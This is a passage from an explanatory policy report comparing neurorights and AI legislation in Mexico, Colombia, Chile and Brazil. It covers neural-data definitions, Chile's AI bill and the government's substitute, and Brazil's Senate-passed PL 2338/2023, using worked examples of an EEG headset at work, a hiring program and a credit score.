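- Certification of every device under criteria set by a new neuroethics commission and COFEPRIS, the federal health regulator. Nobody could sell, buy or use an uncertified device in Mexico.
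- A national register of approved devices and another of the professionals allowed to apply them.
- Express consent before a company transfers neural data to anyone else, naming the data, the purpose and the recipient.
- A ban on automated decisions based on profiles drawn from neural data, and on profiling that significantly affects someone's access to work, education or health care, with exceptions for medical purposes and vital interests.

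The bill's main flaw is that its definitions are too broad. Neural data include any personal information that any technology obtains, directly or indirectly, from the nervous system or from "mental and brain activity". The bill then defines mental activity as cognition, emotional regulation or behaviour, whether intentional or not. Read literally, this covers an exam mark, a browsing history or a typing speed, since all of them are records of cognition or behaviour. Any technology that processes neural data counts as neurotechnology, so the software that marked the exam would need a certificate. Article 10 is broader still. It includes technology that assesses or modifies the anatomy or physiology of "any person or animal", without limiting this to the nervous system, so it would cover a vet's scalpel. A court would probably read these articles more narrowly, but a law that can make an uncertified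 product illegal should not depend on judges to limit its scope.

The bill's timing was also a problem. Its first article presents it as implementing Article 73, fraction XVII, which the senators had asked Congress to change in 2023, but Congress had not changed it. Lagunes filed the bill in July 2024, during a recess and only weeks before that Congress's term ended on 31 August. Congress later abolished INAI and moved its data-protection work to a ministry in 2025.

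The most recent proposal would again amend Article 4. In March 2026 Ricardo Monreal, a Morena deputy, and three colleagues proposed a right to "the exercise and protection" of one's neurorights. The Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2026) sets out the text. One sentence, nearly identical to Chile's, would require the legislature to regulate the use of neurotechnology on people and to safeguard especially brain activity and the information that comes from it. Unlike the Chilean text, the proposal also defines neurorights, as rights concerning brain activity, personal identity, mental privacy and cognitive self-determination. It would also require the state to prevent, investigate, punish and repair violations.

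The Mexican initiative appears to have been drafted with Chile's experience after 2021 in mind. A transitional article would give Congress 365 days to pass a general law covering at least informed consent, proportionality, legitimate purpose and the security of neural data. The deadline carries no penalty, and Mexico's Congress has missed similar deadlines before, but it would at least give campaigners a date to cite. The Chamber sent the initiative to its committee on constitutional matters.

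### Colombia

On 22 July 2025 Colombian Senator Carlos Julio González Villa filed PL 037/2025, which sets out principles for the research, development and application of neuroscience and neurotechnology. The bill reached the Senate's First Committee on 4 August, and the committee's leadership named a rapporteur two days later, according to the report for first debate published by Colombia's Senado (2025). Brazil's Senate had not named a rapporteur for PEC 29/2023 in three years. The Colombian bill had to receive its first debate by 20 June 2026 or lapse. If the committee debated it in time, it can continue until June 2027.

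The Senate report calls the bill a *proyecto de ley*, the usual name for an ordinary bill, not a *proyecto de ley estatutaria*, or statutory bill. An ordinary law can set principles for laboratories and manufacturers, but it cannot amend Law 1581 of 2012, Colombia's data-protection statute, and it would be open to challenge if it regulated the core of a fundamental right. To add neurodata to Law 1581 by name, legislators would have to use the harder statutory procedure.

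Colombia may not gain much by adding an explicit clause on brain data. Law 1581 defines sensitive data as data that affect a person's privacy or whose misuse can lead to discrimination. Its examples, introduced with "such as", include health and biometric data but not brain data. Brain data still fit the general definition well, and the data-protection authority could apply it to them now. Colombia therefore needs an explicit clause less than Brazil does, although a company could more easily contest the regulator's interpretation than a clear statute.

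### A headset at work

Suppose a company supplies EEG headsets to a call centre. The sensors record voltages from each worker's scalp, and software turns them into an attention score from 0 to 100 every minute. The company keeps the voltages and sells only the scores to the employer, who uses them to decide who gets the better shifts. A law that protected only the voltage recordings would not cover this sale, even though the score is what affects the worker.

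None of the texts with a definition is clearly limited to the raw signal, but they vary in how firmly they cover the score.

| Text | What it covers | Voltages | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD as it stands | Closed list of sensitive data, including health and biometric data | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Brazil, PL 522/2022 | Information about nervous-system activity that devices can capture | Yes | Probably |
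| Brazil, PEC 29/2023 | No definition of neurodata | Left to statute | Left to statute |
| Mexico, Lagunes's general law | Information derived directly or indirectly from the nervous system or mental activity | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico, March 2026 amendment | Brain activity and the information that comes from it | Yes | Probably |
| Colombia, Law 1581 as it stands | Data that affect privacy or could lead to discrimination if misused | Probably | Probably |

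The weak point in the Brazilian bill, at least as the press describes it, is the word "capture". A seller could argue that the headset captures voltages and that the score is the company's own estimate. The better answer is that the score is still information about a worker's brain activity, whoever calculated it. Lagunes's draft rules out the seller's argument by covering information obtained indirectly. The draft's breadth is a serious fault when applied to exam marks, but it is useful here. The draft would also cover a wrong score, which matters because an employer can refuse someone a shift because of a bad estimate as easily as a good one.

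Even when a constitutional right covers a worker's brain data, its value depends on the procedure for enforcing it. Girardi could sue Emotiv because Chile's *acción de protección* can be brought against private companies. The closest Mexican action, the *amparo*, works mainly against public authorities, so under Monreal's amendment a call-centre worker would probably have to wait for the general law. Brazilian labour courts apply constitutional rights to private employers, so a worker could cite mental integrity, but the employer would reply that Congress had not yet set the terms. Colombia has the most useful procedure, the *tutela*, a fast action to protect fundamental rights. Claimants can bring it against a private party they depend on, such as an employer, so a Colombian worker could bring one today on privacy grounds, without any neurorights law.

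If the score were treated as sensitive data, an employer in Brazil could no longer rely on a legitimate interest in productivity and would need the worker's specific consent or another narrow ground. But consent is a poor safeguard at work, since someone who needs the job will usually sign. Colombian rules deal with this better than most, because they prohibit making any activity conditional on a person handing over sensitive data. A call centre that offered the better shifts only to workers who wore the headset would be in breach.

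The separate device law would apply first, before the headset reached the call centre. Under Lagunes's bill the manufacturer would need a certificate, and each worker would have to approve the transfer of her score to the employer by name. She could withdraw her consent at any time without penalty. The bill has conflicting rules on what the employer may then do with the score. Article 26 bans profiling that significantly affects access to work, but the rules on employment, as Lagunes summarises them, allow decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal based on neural data if they are fair, transparent and use objective criteria. In a dispute, the worker would cite Article 26 and the employer would cite the employment rules. The bill would be stronger if it prohibited employment decisions based on neural data.

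For this example, a short amendment to data-protection law looks like the best option for the effort involved. It would use an existing authority and could cover the score with a few words about inferred information. It would also need a rule for employment, where consent alone gives workers little protection. The device law offers more protection on paper but depends on a new commission, two registers and a certification system, all for a small market.

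### Why most of the proposals have stalled

Brain data have understandably been a low priority in these countries, where few people own a neurotechnology headset and no domestic scandal has put the subject in the news. Organised opposition explains little of the slow progress. The Brazilian amendment has supporters from left and right but has sat in a committee. In Mexico, Morena and its allies have had the votes to change the constitution since late 2024 and have used them repeatedly on other subjects. Chile's amendment had the advantage of Girardi, a senior senator who pursued it for years with the backing of a committee on future technology. Lagunes came closest to that role in Mexico, but she left the Senate in 2024.

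Legal procedures also cause delays. Mexican senators first had to ask for the power to legislate, and the detailed bill was introduced before they had it. In Colombia, the strongest form of protection requires the most demanding procedure, and even an ordinary bill must get its first debate within a year. General AI bills now compete for the same legislators' attention, and ministers and companies are lobbying over them.

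Cost probably matters too. Rio Grande do Sul's amendment passed unanimously, according to the Neurorights Foundation, and it imposed no specific duty on any company. The proposals that would give workers enforceable rights also require someone to pay for compliance and supervision, and no government in the three countries has yet adopted one as its own proposal.

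## What would Chile's AI bill require, and why does the government want to replace it?

Chile's AI bill would ban a few uses of AI, set strict duties for high-risk systems and let the data-protection agency fine operators that break the rules. The Chamber of Deputies passed this version in October 2025, while Gabriel Boric was president. President Kast's government considers it too restrictive, and on 4 December 2026 it filed a substitute text that leaves penalties to other laws. The existing bill already lets people develop or use AI without prior authorisation, which is advertised as a feature of the substitute.

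### The bill's path since 2023

Deputies from parties as far apart as the Communist Party and the conservative UDI filed the original motion, Boletín 15.869-19, on 24 April 2023, according to the signatures reproduced in Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). They acknowledged basing it on the draft EU regulation, according to the copy published by Diario Constitucional (2024). They also proposed a national AI commission to evaluate and authorise systems, which went further than the EU, where most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products.

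Boric's government filed its own bill, Boletín 16.821-19, on 7 May 2024. By August the Chamber had merged the two bills and kept the government's approach. According to Semanario Local, Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, explained that companies would classify their own systems using an official list of risks and would not need certification before sale. She defended the risk tiers by saying that an algorithm meant to influence emotions is not the same as one that recommends music.

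The Chamber's science committee heard more than 35 organisations and experts in 2023 and 2024, and the government amended the bill five times, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique by two law professors and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica. The bill shrank from more than 30 permanent articles to 18. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation, dates the Chamber's approval to 13 October 2025. Chambers' *Technology M&A 2026* (2025), a guide for lawyers, gives August, but the final vote was more likely in October because the government was still filing amendments in August.

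The bill then spent a year in the Senate's science committee, during which Kast succeeded Boric. The committee, chaired by Senator Rojo Edwards, has five members from left and right. After its unanimous vote in early November 2026, the bill was ready for the full Senate, and the committee set 4 December as a provisional deadline for amendments, CNN Chile reported. The government filed its substitute that day. In 2023, the same committee had concluded that Chile was not ready for a general AI law and should first find out which existing laws AI had made inadequate, according to Amunátegui and colleagues.

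### What the Chamber's text requires

The duties fall on "operators", a term that covers almost everyone in the supply chain. The definitions appear in the Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), the Supreme Court's opinion on the bill as Boric filed it. A provider develops an AI system to sell it or put it into service, and an implementer uses one for anything other than private purposes. Public bodies can be either. Importers, distributors and the Chilean representatives of foreign providers are also operators. According to CNN Chile, the current version covers foreign operators only if they are domiciled in Chile, which could leave out many companies that supply AI to Chileans.

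Article 6 of the bill defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system, so a company can have duties before it has any customers. This makes less clear the distinction supporters draw when they describe the bill as regulating uses of AI and not the technology.

The table combines the tiers in the Chamber's text with the duties and fines in the 2024 bill. The highest fine is the same in the version before the Senate. Fines are in monthly tax units (UTM), with approximate dollar values.

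| Tier | Uses it covers | Main rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Uses incompatible with fundamental rights | Nobody may distribute, sell or put into service a system meant for them | 20,000 UTM (1.4 million US dollars) |
| High risk | Uses with a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone misuses it | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other safeguards | 10,000 UTM (710,000 dollars) |
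| Limited risk | Uses with a minor risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who interact with the system | People must know that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM (350,000 dollars) |
| No evident risk | Everything else | No duties specific to the tier | None |

The 2024 bill banned seven kinds of system:

- subliminal manipulation;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to produce harmful behaviour;
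- sorting people by biometric data on the basis of sensitive characteristics;
- general social scoring;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- assessing people's emotional states.

Some of these bans have exceptions. Subliminal techniques would remain legal for therapy if the patient explicitly consents, according to CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, a summary by a civil-society project. The exception for real-time identification is narrower as written, applying only in highly qualified cases, according to CNN Chile. How police would use it depends on who decides which cases qualify.

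The 2024 bill required high-risk systems to have a process for managing risks, controls on data quality, technical documentation and automatic records of their operation. It also required human oversight and protection against errors and cyberattacks. Providers would have to keep monitoring a system after selling it and act if something went wrong. The Chamber shortened the bill but kept the requirement that humans be able to control and monitor AI systems, as Digital Policy Alert notes. It also added a duty to label synthetic audio, images, video and text.

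The bill defines "incident" unusually broadly, to include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of essential services, but also any violation of fundamental rights and any copyright infringement. A chatbot reproducing a song lyric without permission and a system shutting down a power station would both count as incidents. A supervisor receiving reports of both would need a way to distinguish them, and experts consulted on the bill in 2024 asked for explicit criteria.

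The data-protection agency created by Law 21.719 would supervise all this. It could open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, bring charges and, after hearing the operator's defence, impose a fine. The operator could then challenge the decision in a court of appeals. Deputies removed a technical advisory council from the bill. CADE says a dedicated enforcement authority was also removed, probably a separate AI regulator like the commission in the 2023 motion. Amunátegui and colleagues report a complaint that the agency would receive broad new powers with no clear increase in its budget. This is a serious weakness because the agency is new and must also enforce the data-protection law across the whole economy.

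The bill also allows regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new AI systems before they reach the market. A public body responsible for the relevant field, such as health, would agree a plan with the provider and oversee the trial for a limited time. Providers that kept to the plan could avoid administrative fines, according to the presidential message published with the bill (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República*, 2024). The government also promised measures for small companies, which are less able to afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply.

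### A hiring system under the bill

In the earlier example, a company's program passes fifty of two thousand job applications to a recruiter. The software firm that developed the program is the provider, and the company is the implementer. If the company built the program itself, it is both. Neither needs the state's permission, but they have to classify the program. This should be easy, since recruitment and dismissal count as high-risk uses according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

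The rules on data would probably make the most difference. If the company hired few women in the past, the program may have learned to give lower scores to applications that resemble women's. The provider would have to check the hiring records for this bias and document its response. The program would also have to keep records of its scores so an inspector could later check whether similar candidates were treated similarly.

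Human oversight could be weak. A recruiter who sees only the top fifty of 2,000 applications can correct mistakes only among those fifty, so she would miss a good candidate ranked lower. For oversight to work, someone would have to review a sample of the rejected applications, and the bill's general wording may not make companies do that.

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination could complain to the agency. If the agency finds that the provider ignored its duties, it could fine the provider up to 10,000 UTM, but the fine would not compensate the applicant. The 2024 bill also let anyone harmed by an AI system sue the operator for damages and an order to stop the harmful conduct, through a faster procedure than usual. This right probably did not survive the Chamber's cuts. Amunátegui and colleagues, who analysed the later version, object that its risk system gives the person affected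 no way to obtain redress.

The answer changes if the program also analyses video interviews and scores how nervous the candidates look. The 2024 message proposed banning the assessment of emotions in workplaces, schools, criminal justice and border control. A court would have to decide whether a job interview counts as part of the workplace, although it would be odd to protect employees but not applicants. The same ban could cover a brain-reading headset that scores employees' moods, but attention is harder to describe as an emotion. It is also uncertain how firmly the current bill keeps the ban, because it defines "emotion recognition system" but never uses the term again, as Amunátegui and colleagues point out.

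### The Universidad Católica's criticism

The fullest critique of the bill's design, by Amunátegui and colleagues, came out in December 2025, two months after the Chamber's vote. They argue that a framework law for AI makes as little sense as one for electricity or mathematics. A customer-service chatbot raises problems of consumer law, while one that assists surgeons raises problems of medical liability. Banks, hospitals and transport companies already have specialised regulators, so a general AI law would add a second set of rules and disputes about which authority is in charge.

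The comparison with electricity is a weaker objection than it looks, because the bill also assigns duties according to use, so a customer-service chatbot and a surgical one would fall into different tiers. The objection about general-purpose models is stronger, because they do not fit easily into tiers based on use. This matters most for frontier models. The paper also describes it as surprising that the bill does not prohibit tampering with the data used to train AI systems.

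Their practical objections are about enforcement. They cite experts who expect companies to hide their use of AI because they cannot afford the required measures, and who doubt the agency will have enough staff to catch them. Chile is also a small market with less experience of data-protection law than the EU had when it adopted the AI Act. They also object that some of the bill's promises have no legal effect. For example, Article 1 commits the state to promoting AI infrastructure, but no later article explains how.

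Boric's science ministry responded to the charge that the bill would slow companies down by saying that the bill requires no prior authorisation and that the authorities would check compliance only afterwards. This answers part of the objection, because a company would not have to wait for official approval. But it would still have to prepare its risk assessment and documentation before launch, which may be the larger burden for a small developer. CADE quotes Aldo Valle, who succeeded Etcheverry as minister, as arguing more broadly that the bill offered "protected rights, enabled innovation, and public trust".

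Amunátegui and colleagues propose replacing the tiers with rules for each sector and minimum technical standards for how developers build and train models. They would remove the bill's fines and leave compensation to the courts. A developer certified under an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, or under the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, would be legally presumed to have taken proper care, and a person suing it would have to prove otherwise. They want stricter rules for the state, because citizens find it harder to hold the state liable than a company. Public bodies would have to register the AI they use and have it audited before letting it influence decisions on benefits.

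The presumption of care is flawed because a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, can still produce a biased program. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance and has no certification scheme of its own. A rejected applicant who went to court would therefore face a presumption in the company's favour based on little evidence about the program that rejected her.

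Relying on the courts also assumes that people know they have been harmed and can afford to sue. The paper acknowledges that digital technology often causes small losses to many people, few of whom have a realistic way to claim compensation. In hiring, for example, an applicant sees her own rejection but not the pattern across two thousand applications, which an agency with access to the program's records could find. Employment is missing from the paper's examples of priority sectors, which are consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. The paper's proposals for the state are more convincing, because an audit before use does not depend on a citizen noticing the error.

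### The government's substitute

Ximena Lincolao, Kast's science minister, has called Boric's bill "incongruous" and objects to its reliance on a European law centred on preventing risks and prohibiting uses, according to T13. The countries she looks to as models include the United States and Singapore. *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that in September 2026, while her ministry was drafting the substitute, she travelled to Washington with a delegation to discuss AI regulation, on a programme that included NASA and the White House.

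She argues that Chile should take part in developing AI, and told Cooperativa.cl that a country that merely observes is "a passenger". She said the government wants to enable development, creation, testing and experimentation at every level. She also says Chile doesn't have to choose between innovation and safety. Boric's ministers said much the same about their own bill, but the two sides disagree about whether private companies need AI-specific duties before anyone has been harmed.

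Olmos and Rivera describe the substitute as a framework law to enable the development, use and adoption of AI. It requires no prior authorisation, focuses heavily on the state and leaves penalties to general and sector-specific laws. Lincolao says it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". In October, the ministry planned to drop the risk categories, which form the main structure of the Chamber's text.

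Much of this resembles what a Universidad Católica paper recommended a year earlier, including the attention to public bodies and the use of existing laws for penalties. But the government has kept the idea of a framework law, which the paper opposed. The paper also recommended binding technical standards for developers alongside removing the tiers. Without such standards, or something similar, a law that relies on the courts would give judges little basis for assessing a company's conduct.

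The freedom from prior authorisation would change less than the wording suggests, because Chile's constitution already lets people carry on any lawful business, subject to the laws that regulate it, and the Chamber's text does not require permits either. An explicit rule could still matter if a regulator later tried to require permits. It could also be hard to reconcile with Girardi v. Emotiv, in which the Supreme Court considered it essential for the authorities to examine brain-reading headsets before sale. Many of these headsets rely on AI software, so their sellers could cite the new law against such an examination.

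Leaving penalties to other laws would mean relying mainly on two statutes for the hiring program. One is the new data-protection law, which gives people rights against significant decisions made solely by automated means, including rights to an explanation and human intervention. The company would argue that a recruiter makes the final choice. An applicant among the 1,950 people the program filtered out could reply that no human looked at her application, which seems the better argument. The agency could impose large fines under this law.

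The other statute is Law 20.609, against discrimination. As enacted in 2012, it allows fines of 5 to 50 UTM (at most about 3,500 dollars), which is far below the 10,000 UTM in the AI bill and unlikely to worry a large employer. The applicant would also have to show that the program discriminated, and she might have no evidence if the company is not required to keep records of its scores. If the government wants to rely on existing laws, it will probably have to strengthen some of them.

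Experts warned in September that the difficult part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*). Neither side has much evidence from experience, because Chile's bill has never been in force and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules that Lincolao considers too heavy. Nobody can therefore show that the Chilean bill drove investment away. The case for keeping duties on private companies is strongest where the people affected cannot see what an AI system did, as in hiring, and weaker for products whose faults customers notice quickly and can complain about under ordinary consumer law.

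### The dispute over tax breaks

The substitute took longer than planned partly because of disagreement within the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the Finance Ministry, the president's advisers and Segpres (the ministry that manages the government's legislation) raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft. The most contentious proposal was to give technology companies accelerated depreciation of 100 per cent.

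Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits over several years. Under Lincolao's proposal, a technology company could deduct all of it at once. For example, a profitable company that pays tax at 25 per cent and buys servers for 100 million dollars would save 25 million dollars in tax in the first year, instead of the 5 million it would save by spreading the deduction evenly over five years. The state would recover the difference later, when the company had nothing left to deduct for the servers, but would have less revenue in the meantime. Companies that buy a lot of hardware, such as data-centre operators, would benefit most, while a start-up that rents computing power and makes no profit would gain little.

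T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported in mid-November that the finance minister's team had rejected the idea. Tax incentives were among the matters left for debate when the substitute reached the Senate. Senators cannot add them on their own, so Lincolao would first have to persuade the Finance Ministry.

### Copyright and deepfakes

The other matter left for debate was the use of copyrighted works, on which the government had already lost a vote. On 20 May 2026 the Chamber of Deputies voted 104 to 43 to reject a copyright exception for data analysis. Developers usually have to copy enormous numbers of texts, images and recordings to train AI models. An exception would let them do this without asking or paying the owners. Boric's 2024 bill contained a similar proposal.

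Japan has such an exception. Supporters argue that no developer can negotiate with millions of authors, and that a country without an exception will push AI development abroad. Writers and musicians answer that companies would profit from their work and then sell products that compete with it. Both arguments have some force, but the supporters' argument is weaker in Chile than in a country with large AI developers, because foreign companies already train their models elsewhere. An exception would mainly help Chilean universities and small firms, and Congress could limit it to research or to works whose owners have not objected.

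In July, after the defeat, finance minister Jorge Quiroz promised a "third version" of the article, although members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that it belonged in the government's large economic reform package, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). The article would fit more naturally in the AI bill, but a dispute with artists could then hold up the rest of Lincolao's law.

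Deputies have been much more willing to regulate deepfakes, realistic imitations of a person made with AI. In July 2026 the Chamber approved a separate bill in general with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The bill, Boletín 17.795-19, creates a right to "digital integrity" that protects a person's image, body and voice. The right continues after death, so heirs could act against someone who used AI to recreate a dead relative without permission, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026).

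At the committee stage, the bill required consent from a person before anyone made or shared a realistic imitation of them, and let the person withdraw that consent later, according to the regional news site TVR. It also set duties for online platforms and gave victims remedies through the courts and administrative bodies. The legal director of SCD, a Chilean copyright society, supported the idea because artists were concerned about deepfakes.

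This protection goes further than the labelling duty in the general AI bill. Labelling a video as fake does little for a woman whose face somebody has placed in a pornographic film. A consent rule would give her grounds to have the video removed, even if viewers knew it was fake. The rule will need exceptions for satire and news reporting, since a politician could otherwise use it to suppress an obvious parody.

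## What would Brazil's AI bill require, and why has it taken so long?

PL 2338/2023 would ban several uses of AI, impose duties on companies that develop or use high-risk systems, and make developers pay authors for using their works in training. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it almost two years later. The deputies held their own hearings, the proposal needed a companion bill from the executive, and the Chamber's leaders wanted an agreement with senators but did not reach one before the October 2026 elections.

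### How the Senate arrived at its text

Brazil's first attempt at a general AI law was much milder. PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, consisted mostly of principles and imposed few enforceable duties. The Chamber passed it in September 2021. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recall in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that much of the private sector preferred a law of this kind. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the stricter bill that followed and campaigned for it.

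According to The Brazilian Report, an English-language news site, senators worried that PL 21/2020 was moving too fast and was not robust enough. They therefore asked a commission of jurists to write a replacement. The commission, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, worked throughout 2022 and delivered its draft that December. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

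A temporary Senate committee took over the bill in August 2023. Its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, belongs to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, while President Lula's government backed the risk-based approach. Gomes rewrote the bill several times as senators filed 198 amendments. The committee put off its vote five times after May 2024, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024), an investigation by the Brazilian news site Núcleo.

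The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it five days later. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record, lists only four senators who voted against it. One was Hamilton Mourão, who had co-signed the proposal on mental integrity the year before. The same decision archived PL 21/2020, the deputies' own bill, and the deputies are now revising the Senate's bill. Some summaries date the Senate's approval to 2025, probably because the Senate did not forward the bill until 17 March of that year.

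### A credit score under the bill

Suppose a bus driver in Recife asks her bank for a loan of 20,000 reais. The bank uses a scoring program it bought from a software company. The program calculates a score from her repayment history, income and postcode. She gets 420 points out of 1,000, and the bank refuses the loan. Under the bill, the software company is the developer and the bank is the "applicator", the party that uses the system for its own benefit.

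**Preliminary assessment.** The bank could do a short self-assessment to classify the program's risk before using it, but would not have to. In *Complementação de Voto*, his opinion of 28 November 2024, Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the assessment because he considered it important for sorting systems by risk. However, he changed it from a legal duty to a good practice. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, wants the duty restored. It argues that a compulsory assessment would not slow innovation, because the bill already exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The coalition is right that the change matters, because the heavier duties all depend on the classification, and a bank that never classifies its program can more easily overlook them.

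The bill bans systems in its top tier, **excessive risk**. These include systems that harm people by manipulating their behaviour or exploiting their vulnerabilities, systems that predict crime from someone's personality or past conduct, and autonomous weapons. The bill also bans real-time facial recognition in public places, except when police use it to investigate serious crimes with a judge's permission, find missing people, respond to some crimes in progress or recapture fugitives. The ban on social scoring applies only to public authorities, so it would not affect the bank.

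The **high-risk** tier includes systems that decide who gets a job, a university place or a medical diagnosis, and systems that help judges establish facts. The jurists' draft also named credit scoring, as the law firm Covington noted, but the Senate's text does not. It covers systems that determine access to private and public services "deemed essential", and the bank and the driver would probably disagree about whether a loan is one. The bank could cite Brazil's strike law, which lists bank clearing as an essential service but not lending. The driver could answer that the bill expressly includes private services, and that many families depend on credit to buy a fridge or repair a roof.

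Regulators could add credit scoring to the high-risk list, because the bill lets them add uses if they give reasons. Gomes defended this open list against industry groups that wanted a closed one. Even so, Congress would do better to name credit scoring in the bill, as the EU AI Act does. Gomes thanked Febraban, the banks' federation, for supporting his text, but that does not show that the banks got credit scoring removed.

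**Rights.** Whatever the program's risk tier, the driver would have the right to know she was dealing with an AI system, to have her data protected and not to be discriminated against. The bill's definition of discrimination includes using criteria that seem neutral but put a group at an unlawful or abusive disadvantage. Using postcodes can do this in a city where Black and white residents live in different neighbourhoods. If the program counted as high-risk, she could also demand an explanation of the score, contest it and have a person review it.

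These extra rights have limits. Trade secrets can restrict the explanation, and companies need only do what the state of the technology allows. Human review may also achieve little if a bank employee just looks at the 420 points and agrees. Gomes recognised this problem elsewhere in his opinion, when he refused to exempt court systems with human supervision from the high-risk tier because people can rely too heavily on an AI system's output.

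**Algorithmic impact assessment.** Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into use, the developer or the applicator would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Companies could choose their own method, but the assessment would have to cover risks, benefits and measures to reduce harm. The bank could check, for example, whether people with similar repayment records got similar scores in rich and poor neighbourhoods. The bank would have to publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets.

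**Supervision.** The Central Bank would oversee the bank's use of the program, because the bill leaves each sector to its existing regulator. The ANPD, the data-protection authority, would coordinate these regulators and directly supervise activities that have no regulator. Earlier drafts proposed a single central authority, but the Senate dropped this in 2024. The arrangement makes sense for banks, which already answer to a well-staffed regulator. It is less clear how regulators would divide the work of supervising the software company, which might sell the same program to banks, landlords and shops.

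The bill's maximum fine is 50 million reais per breach, roughly 9 million US dollars, and a company's fine cannot exceed 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil. This would hurt a small lender but have little effect on a large one. Itaú, the country's largest private bank, made a profit of about 41 billion reais in 2024, so the maximum fine is less than half a day's profit. A regulator could also suspend the AI system, which a large bank would have more reason to fear.

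**Civil liability.** A fine goes to the state, so the driver would have to sue for compensation. Pacheco's original bill made companies liable for harm from high-risk systems even if they were not at fault. The Senate's text refers instead to existing law. The change makes little difference to the driver, because the Consumer Defence Code already makes providers liable for defective services without proof of fault. But the bill would require a judge to shift the burden of proof to the company if she was in a weak position to prove her case or if the way the system works made proof too difficult.

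### What senators removed

Gomes made most of his concessions in the last two weeks before the vote. He said the resulting bill relied much less on checks before a system reaches the market, and contrasted it with Europe's precautionary approach. The bill still went further than industry wanted, for example in its open high-risk list and copyright section.

| Earlier provision | Text the Senate passed | Who pressed for the change |
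|---|---|---|
| High-risk status for algorithms that recommend and distribute content online | Removed; only a separate law may regulate content moderation and recommendation | Senators Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas; technology companies |
| Threats to information integrity and democracy as grounds for adding high-risk uses | Removed | Marcos Rogério |
| Compulsory preliminary assessment | Good practice | Mecias de Jesus had proposed deleting it |
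| Ban on any system that makes child sexual abuse material possible, whatever its purpose | Ban only on systems with that purpose | Technology companies, according to anonymous sources in Congress |
| Rules on mass layoffs and workers' participation in impact assessments | Guidelines for public authorities | The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) |

The change on social media caused the most controversy. High-risk status would have required companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok to document how their recommendation algorithms work and check them for bias. The minutes of the committee's final meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), record that Gomes removed the provision in response to amendments by the three senators in the table. He called it too generic and said its imprecision could harm freedom of expression.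 He also accepted an amendment by Rogério, not among those accepted two days earlier, that reserved the subject for a separate law.

Rogério objected mainly to "information integrity", the draft's term for the reliability and accuracy of information. He asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable, and warned of a "ministry of truth". Humberto Costa, a senator from Lula's Workers' Party, had defended the idea earlier in the meeting, arguing that the bill dealt with those who produce information using AI, not those who spread it. He said that someone who pays an AI company for an article should be able to trust what it contains.

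Rogério's objection to the criterion was reasonable, since a regulator could have used such a vague phrase against lawful speech. It applies less well to the recommendation algorithms, because a company can document how its system chooses videos and test whether it treats groups of users differently without any official deciding which videos are true.

The minutes show which senators proposed what, but the evidence of lobbying by technology companies comes largely from Núcleo's anonymous sources. In the Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), Núcleo reported that people in the Senate considered it common knowledge that these companies drafted amendments for senators. The Senate cited data-protection law in refusing to release the names of visitors to the committee's last meetings. CNI's influence is better documented because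 it lobbied openly and presented its proposals directly to the Senate and a ministry.

Workers lost less protection than it first appears. Costa complained that app workers already lose their accounts without knowing why, and asked for human review of such decisions. Gomes did not add that rule, but systems that decide on dismissals or access to self-employed work remain in the high-risk tier, so the people affected could still demand a review. Workers did lose the right to take part in the impact assessment, where they might have caught a problem before anyone lost a job.

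The narrower ban on child abuse material is harder to defend. Producing such material is already a crime, but a ban limited to systems designed for it gives makers of general image generators less reason to block this use. The earlier wording was too broad, because almost any image generator can be misused this way. A duty to take reasonable precautions would have avoided both problems. The final text removed a broader duty of this kind, which required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before a commercial launch. Developers of the most widely used models would still face separate rules on systemic risk.

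### Payment for training data

In Chile, deputies rejected an exception that would have let developers copy protected works without permission. Brazil's Senate went further in the authors' favour and wrote a right to payment into its AI bill. As Zanatta and Rielli describe it, the section on copyright has three parts:

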